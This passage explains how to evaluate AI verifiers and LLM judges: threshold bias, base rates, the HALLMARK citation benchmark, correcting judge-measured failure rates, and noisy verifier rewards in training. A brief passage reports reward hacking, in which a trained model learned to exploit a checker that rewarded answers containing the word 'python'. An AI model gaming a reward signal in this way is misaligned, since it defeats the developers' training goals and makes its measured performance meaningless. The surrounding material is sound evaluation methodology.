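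Using LLaVA's token numbers with a model that has a different vocabulary is even worse. For Qwen2-VL and a version of LLaVA built on Mistral, the two-token method gave F1 scores of about 0.667, as if the models had always or nearly always said "yes". The eight-token method gave 0.00, as if they had always said "no". With the right tokens for each vocabulary, their F1 scores were between 0.85 and 0.92. Researchers who get an F1 of 0.667 on an even test should therefore check their own code before blaming the model.

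Nobody knows how many published results this affects. Jayakumar and Thilak looked at six papers that report improvements over LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial questions. None describes its method for reading the answers, and five report improvements smaller than the six points that the reading method alone can produce. Their starting scores for the same model range from 73.5 to 82.1, though other differences, such as the prompt or numerical precision, could also explain this range. If a paper used the same reading method before and after its improvement, the comparison may still be fair.

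### Moving the threshold until half the answers are "yes"

When a model gives a score or a probability instead of a bare verdict, researchers can correct its bias by moving the threshold above which they count the answer as "yes". Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, separates the two things involved. Sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart the model's evidence for right and wrong answers lies. The criterion, c, is where it draws the line between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas, which in terms of TPR and TNR are

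d′ = z(TPR) − z(1 − TNR)

c = −½ × (z(TPR) + z(1 − TNR))

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.95) = 1.64. The formulas assume that the evidence for right answers and the evidence for wrong answers each follow a bell curve, and that the curves have equal width.

The model with a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 40% has a d′ of 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39 and a c of −0.95. The negative criterion means that it answers "yes" too readily. If researchers moved the threshold to the midpoint between the curves (c = 0), both rates would be about 76%. Its accuracy on an even test would rise from 67.5% to 76%, although its sensitivity would be unchanged. So balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the match ratio, but a badly placed threshold still lowers it.

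On a test with equal numbers of correct and corrupted answers, researchers can remove answer bias without the labels by sorting the items by score and counting the top half as "yes". The share of "yes" answers is (TPR + 1 − TNR)/2, where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates, and setting this share to one half gives TPR = TNR. Accuracy then depends only on how well the model's scores separate correct answers from corrupted ones.

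In the pilot study *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked four commercial models whether a person or an AI had written each of a set of German chat messages. With every prompt, each model recognised at most 16% of the AI messages. The models also rated their confidence, and Claude Opus 4.6's ratings would rank a random AI message as more likely to be AI-written than a random human one between 69% and 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. Its ratings therefore separated the messages to some extent, but its threshold for answering "AI" was in the wrong place, which moving the threshold can correct. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the figure was only 20% to 34%. Its ratings tended to put the messages in the wrong order, which moving the threshold cannot correct.

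Taking the top half as correct relies on knowing that half of the answers are right, which the researchers know because the designer built the test that way. Someone who uses the model to check real answers usually doesn't know what share of them are right, and may have only one answer, with no others to rank it against.

If the share of correct answers is not one half, accepting only the top-ranked half causes errors. Suppose 80% of the answers are correct and the model ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one. Accepting the top half would wrongly reject 30% of all the answers, so accuracy would be 70%. Accepting every answer would give 80%.

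The rule also makes comparisons unfair if researchers apply it to only one of the models. A biased model gains a lot from it, while an unbiased model with the same sensitivity gains nothing. A model that guesses at random doesn't gain either, because its accuracy is still 50%.

Stating the class balance in the prompt raises similar problems. Laubrock told models a base rate and compared how they adjusted with how an ideal observer would. Models with only basic training adjusted too little, and most of those trained further as assistants adjusted too much. A sentence such as "half of these answers are wrong" can therefore change different models' scores by different amounts.

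There are ways to correct the bias without using the test's balance:

- Tune the threshold on separate labelled items. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SUMMAC*, did this for programs that check whether a summary agrees with its source. Their six datasets contain between 7% and 91% consistent summaries, so they chose a threshold for each dataset on one part and measured balanced accuracy on the other.
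- Measure the bias on empty questions. For *yes* and *no* questions about adjectives, *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity* (2024) replaced the statement in the prompt with an empty text or a placeholder. Any preference for "yes" must then come from the model or the wording, and the researchers corrected the real answers for it.
- Report a measure that needs no threshold, such as the share of match-mismatch pairs in which the match gets the higher score. Laban and colleagues used this as their second measure, under its usual name, ROC-AUC.

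A few labelled examples can be enough to improve a detector's decision threshold. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a detector of misbehaviour by AI systems that ranked cases well on most of 31 benchmarks but gave wrong estimates of how common misbehaviour was in each. With a threshold of 0.5, its median F1 was 0.71. Fitting the threshold to ten labelled items per benchmark raised this to 0.79, and tuning on more labels raised it to 0.82. An automatic correction that used no labels made the results worse. On validated labels, however, the default threshold did just as well, and a threshold fitted to ten labels lowered F1 slightly.

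The right threshold also depends on its purpose. *Verify with Caution* (2025) used one AI system's labelled output to tune fact-checking programs, then used those programs to estimate how often other systems made errors. Choosing the threshold that gave the right error rate on the labelled output consistently improved these estimates, while choosing the one with the highest balanced accuracy made them worse. Taking the top half on an even test is much like the first method, but it uses the designer's knowledge of the match ratio instead of labels.

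A score with the top half counted as "yes" is still worth reporting, as long as the researchers say what they did and treat every model the same way. Developers can use it to see how much a model could gain from a better threshold. Users who will only ask the model for a verdict need its TPR and TNR without any tuning.

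## What a balanced score says about use where errors are rare

On a balanced test, half of the answers are wrong. In real use, the share of wrong answers (the prevalence) is often much lower, which makes a rejection less likely to be correct. Suppose a model has a TPR and a TNR of 0.9. If half of the answers are wrong, 90% of the answers it rejects are wrong, but if only 1% are wrong, that figure drops to 8%.

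If 100 of 10,000 answers are wrong, a model that rejects 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones will reject 90 wrong answers and 990 right ones. Only 90 of its 1,080 rejections are correct.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula, with w for the prevalence:

share of rejected answers that are wrong = w × TNR / (w × TNR + (1 − w) × (1 − TPR))

The top of the fraction is the share of all answers that are both wrong and rejected, and the bottom is the share that the model rejects for good or bad reasons. For the same model, this gives:

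| Prevalence | Rejected answers that are wrong | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.01% |

The last column shows that the model can still be useful when errors are rare. At a prevalence of 1%, keeping only the accepted answers cuts the share of wrong ones by a factor of nine but also discards a tenth of the right ones. This is worthwhile if a computer can easily produce new answers, but not if a person has to check every rejection.

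### Reweighting the two rates

The objection holds for the headline score, but an even test also gives the TPR and TNR, which anyone can put into the formula with a different prevalence. The 8% above comes from such rates. A test with the natural mix would be a poor way to measure these rates, because only about ten of 1,000 answers would be wrong.

When errors are rare, the share of a model's rejections that are correct depends heavily on its false-alarm rate (1 − TPR). Suppose a model has a TNR of 0.9 and wrongly rejects 1% of 500 correct answers. If 1% of the answers it sees in use are wrong, about 48% of its rejections would be correct. But the false-alarm rate has a standard error of 0.44 points, and a change of one standard error in either direction would move that share to 39% or 62%. With 5,000 correct answers, the range narrows to between 44% and 51%. Correct answers are often easy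 to collect, so a designer can add more of them to estimate the false-alarm rate more precisely and still calculate TPR and TNR separately.

Reweighting changes only how often right and wrong answers occur. It assumes that the model judges each kind as accurately in use as in the test, so natural errors have to be as hard to detect as the corrupted answers. If a model rejects 90% of corrupted answers but only 50% of natural errors, it will miss 50 of the 100 wrong answers in the example instead of 10, and 4.8% of its rejections will be correct instead of 8.3%.

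Models that make fewer errors also tend to make errors that are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge each other's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions, using four right and four wrong answers per question where possible. The TNR fell substantially as the model that wrote the answers got stronger, while the TPR rose only slightly. The TPR depended mainly on the question's difficulty and was higher for easy questions. So a developer who measures the TNR on a weak model's errors, then reweights for a strong model's lower error rate, will probably get a result that is too optimistic.

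### Real and invented citations in HALLMARK

Errors are rare in citation checking, for example, and a false alarm can do harm. Scientific conferences now screen papers for references that a language model has made up, and a false alarm accuses an innocent author. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested language models and other tools on 2,526 citations, 1,036 of them real and 1,490 false.

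The real citations come from DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and nearly all are for papers at five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. Kim and colleagues checked that each title appeared in at least two databases, that the authors and conference fitted together, and that any DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) worked. The false citations have four origins:

- Altered: a program changed part of a real citation, for instance by swapping in another paper's authors or turning "Attention Is All You Need" into "Attention Is All You Want".
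- Model-written: mostly GPT-5.1 invented the citation. The researchers discarded about 12% of these because they were too similar to real papers.
- Adversarial: the citation was designed to get past a particular check, for example by combining a working DOI with an invented title and authors.
- Real-world: 108 false citations that audits had found in published papers.

Even so, a later check of the main public set showed that 27 supposedly false citations were real. Of these, 23 came from the 113 model-written ones, so a fifth of that group had the wrong label. The following table shows how often three models flagged citations as false after the correction:

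| Origin | Citations | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | 410 | 87% | 94% | 85% |
| Model-written | 90 | 73% | 72% | 66% |
| Adversarial | 60 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Real-world | 46 | 98% | 94% | 89% |
| Real citations (false alarms) | 513 | 53% | 70% | 41% |

DeepSeek flagged 72% of the model-written citations, the hardest kind, but it also flagged 70% of the real ones, so it could hardly tell the two apart.

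The real-world false citations were about as easy to detect as the altered ones, or slightly easier. This is only weak evidence that altered citations are a fair substitute, because audits can't collect the false citations they miss. Also, more than half of the 72 citations that Kim and colleagues analyzed were to entirely invented papers, which models often flag simply because they don't recognize them.

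A further set of 341 citations avoids the first problem. ChatGPT wrote them for short literature reviews, and researchers checked each one by hand and found 169 false. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 96% of the invented papers but only 18% of the real papers cited with the wrong authors. It caught 94% of the false citations by GPT-3.5 and 58% of those by the stronger GPT-4, which fits the pattern Zhou and colleagues found.

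The false-alarm rates changed too. Sonnet's fell from 16% on the main set to 6% on the ChatGPT citations, while Qwen's rose from 53% to 86%. GPT-5.1's rose from 41% to 76% on machine-learning papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them too recent to be in its training data. The matches in a test, like the mismatches, therefore need to resemble those found in use.

### How many flags a reviewer can trust

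Kim and colleagues assume that about 2% of the citations in conference papers are false. This is a rough estimate, because audits usually count affected papers rather than citations. The balanced accuracy and the 30% figure for Gemini in this table follow from the published rates:

| Model | False citations caught | Real citations flagged | Balanced accuracy | Correct flags at 2% prevalence | Correct flags at 30% |
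|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 71.3% | 16.3% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 87.6% | 10.7% | 72% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 71.3% | 4.0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 60.5% | 2.6% | 36% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 have the same balanced accuracy, but they would be very different to work with. Among 10,000 citations, 200 of them false, Gemini would catch 95 of the false ones and wrongly flag 490 true ones. GPT-5.1 would catch 167 and wrongly flag about 4,000.

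Balanced accuracy depends on the difference between the share of false citations caught and the share of real ones flagged, while the share of flags that are correct depends on the ratio of the two. This is why Opus leads on balanced accuracy and Gemini leads on the share of flags that are correct, however common false citations are.

If errors are rare and reviewers have little time, Kim and colleagues recommend deploying a tool with few false alarms that still catches a useful share of the errors. If errors are common, as in a queue of suspicious papers, or if missing one would have serious consequences, they recommend a tool that catches more and leaves people to sort out the false alarms. In every case, they want a person to review each flag before anyone treats it as a finding.

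They also tried combining bibtex-updater, a program that looks up citations in databases, with Sonnet 4.6. The program decides the clear cases and passes the rest to Sonnet. The combination caught 99% of the false citations and flagged 3.7% of the real ones. These figures are probably optimistic, since bibtex-updater and the benchmark were developed together. Even at these rates, if 2% of citations were false, about two thirds of the combination's flags would be false alarms.

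### Comparing models through an imperfect judge

Sometimes it doesn't matter which answers are wrong, only how often each of several models fails. Collot and colleagues ask which automatic judge is best for this purpose. If a share x of a model's answers are wrong, the judge flags a share TNR of those and a share 1 − TPR of the rest:

observed failure rate = TNR × x + (1 − TPR) × (1 − x) = false-alarm rate + J × x

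When researchers compare two models, the false-alarm rate cancels out, and the observed difference is J times the true difference. A judge with a J of 0.5 makes every difference look half its true size.

Suppose the two judges of policy violations from their first example, Judge A (J = 0.61, with 15% false alarms) and Judge B (J = 0.49, with 8%), assess two models that fail 10% and 20% of the time:

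| | First model | Second model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Judge A's figure | 21.1% | 27.2% | 6.1 points |
| Judge B's figure | 12.9% | 17.8% | 4.9 points |

Judge B's figures are closer to the truth for both models, but Judge A preserves more of the difference between the models. Judge B has higher accuracy and F1, so choosing a judge by either metric would mean using the worse one for comparing models.

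Solving the equation for x recovers the true rate:

true failure rate = (observed failure rate − false-alarm rate) / J

For Judge A and the first model, this is (21.1 − 15)/0.61 = 10%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction the same way and credits it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges with random error rates. Each judge assessed five models with true failure rates between 1% and 50%, and the best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. (The main text gives 200 responses per model and 800 labelled examples for choosing the judge, but the appendix gives 2,000 of each.)

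| Measure used to choose the judge | Picked the best judge | Average loss in correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro-F1 (average F1 of the two labels) | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

The loss from using accuracy more than doubled when violations were very rare in the labelled examples. But the simulation probably makes the choice look easier than it is, because it drew the judges' rates evenly from 0 to 100%, which made half of the judges worse than guessing.

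J also doesn't account for random noise, which matters when two judges have similar scores. In their other example, Judge A has the higher J (0.225 against 0.20) but a false alarm rate of 2.5%, while Judge B raises no false alarms. Given 500 responses from each of two models, one that fails 10% of the time and one that fails 20%, Judge A would rank the models in the wrong order about 6% of the time and Judge B about 3%. Judge B shrinks the measured difference between the models slightly more, but its measured failure rates vary much less by chance because it raises no false alarms. In the first example, the two judges would do almost equally well.

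### When the correction becomes fragile

The correction requires the judge's error rates, which researchers usually estimate from a set of answers with human labels. If failures are rare, a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate can greatly change the corrected figure. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to find similar comments among 65,704 pairs of review comments. On pairs with known labels, the model identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly marked 3 of 94 others as similar. If a judge with these error rates marked 5% of all pairs as similar, the corrected figure would be 2.2%. One more false alarm among the 94 would lower it to 0.9%.

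A small J also makes the result unstable, because the formula divides by J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this and adds that using one set of labelled answers to correct results for several models assumes that the judge treats all the models alike. A judge that is lenient toward its own model family breaks this assumption. The review-comment study had a similar gap, because none of its labelled pairs consisted of two human-written comments.

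The correction also doesn't help when a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that recognized only about a fifth of known failure patterns in a commercial system. The judge reported no failures in one batch. With no flags and a false-alarm rate of zero, the formula gives a failure rate of zero however many failures the judge missed, and only human labels can show the true number.

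*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing a confidence interval with the corrected rate and proposes a way to choose which answers to label so that the interval is narrower.

### Verifiers as rewards in training

J plays the same role when developers use a verifier's verdicts as rewards. A right answer earns an average reward equal to the TPR and a wrong one an average reward equal to the false acceptance rate, so the gap between them is J. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give these error rates for three verifiers of mathematical answers:

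| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, tested on artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers in an unexpected format, whereas language models tend to accept too many wrong answers. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, seems to be an exception, as it accepted only 2.0% of corrupted answers. But it may accept many more of the plausible mistakes that a model makes during training.

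The AceMath figures come from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025), which estimated the error rates of reward models and used them to correct the training signal. The correction raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 points on programming. If the estimated false acceptance rate is too low, the correction will be too weak, but the gains suggest that even an imperfect estimate can help.

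Training can often tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi cite a model that reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards, though another model's training collapsed at 30%. Errors that the model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and the trained model's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. This checker would have had a perfect TNR on a test without such answers.

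The rates can also change as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier's TNR fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the answers came from stronger models. They recommend measuring both error rates on the trained model's outputs at the start and end of training.

### Choosing a natural mix, an even mix or both

An even mix is the better choice for comparing verifiers, or for finding out which kinds of error they miss.

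A natural mix is better for questions about one use, such as how many flags reviewers will have to handle each week or how many of those flags will be correct. It includes the errors that occur in that use and the correct answers that cause false alarms there. It also measures the false-alarm rate well, since almost all the items are correct.

Missed errors are much harder to count from a random sample of real use. In the example of 10,000 answers, the model accepts 8,920, of which only ten are wrong. Someone who checks 200 of the accepted answers has about an 80% chance of finding none of the ten. When errors are this rare, it is usually best to estimate the TNR from an even test, with as many natural errors as the designer can collect, and to use a random sample from real use to estimate the false-alarm rate and the share of flags that are correct. If the false-alarm rates in the two differ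 a lot, the even test's correct answers are a poor match for those in real use, and its TNR may be unreliable too.

Whatever the mix, readers can only reweight the results if the report includes:

- the match ratio and the numbers of matches and mismatches
- the TPR and TNR, with the four counts behind them and any missing verdicts
- the origin of the wrong answers, with a separate TNR for each origin
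- the assumed prevalence behind any claim about practical use, preferably with results for several values
- the exact version of the model and the date of the test.

The date matters because providers can change a model without changing its name. Between May and September 2026, Claude Opus 4.7's false-alarm rate on the same HALLMARK citations rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, and the share of false citations it caught rose from 75% to 91%. If 2% of citations were false, the share of its flags that were correct would have dropped from 18% to 11%.
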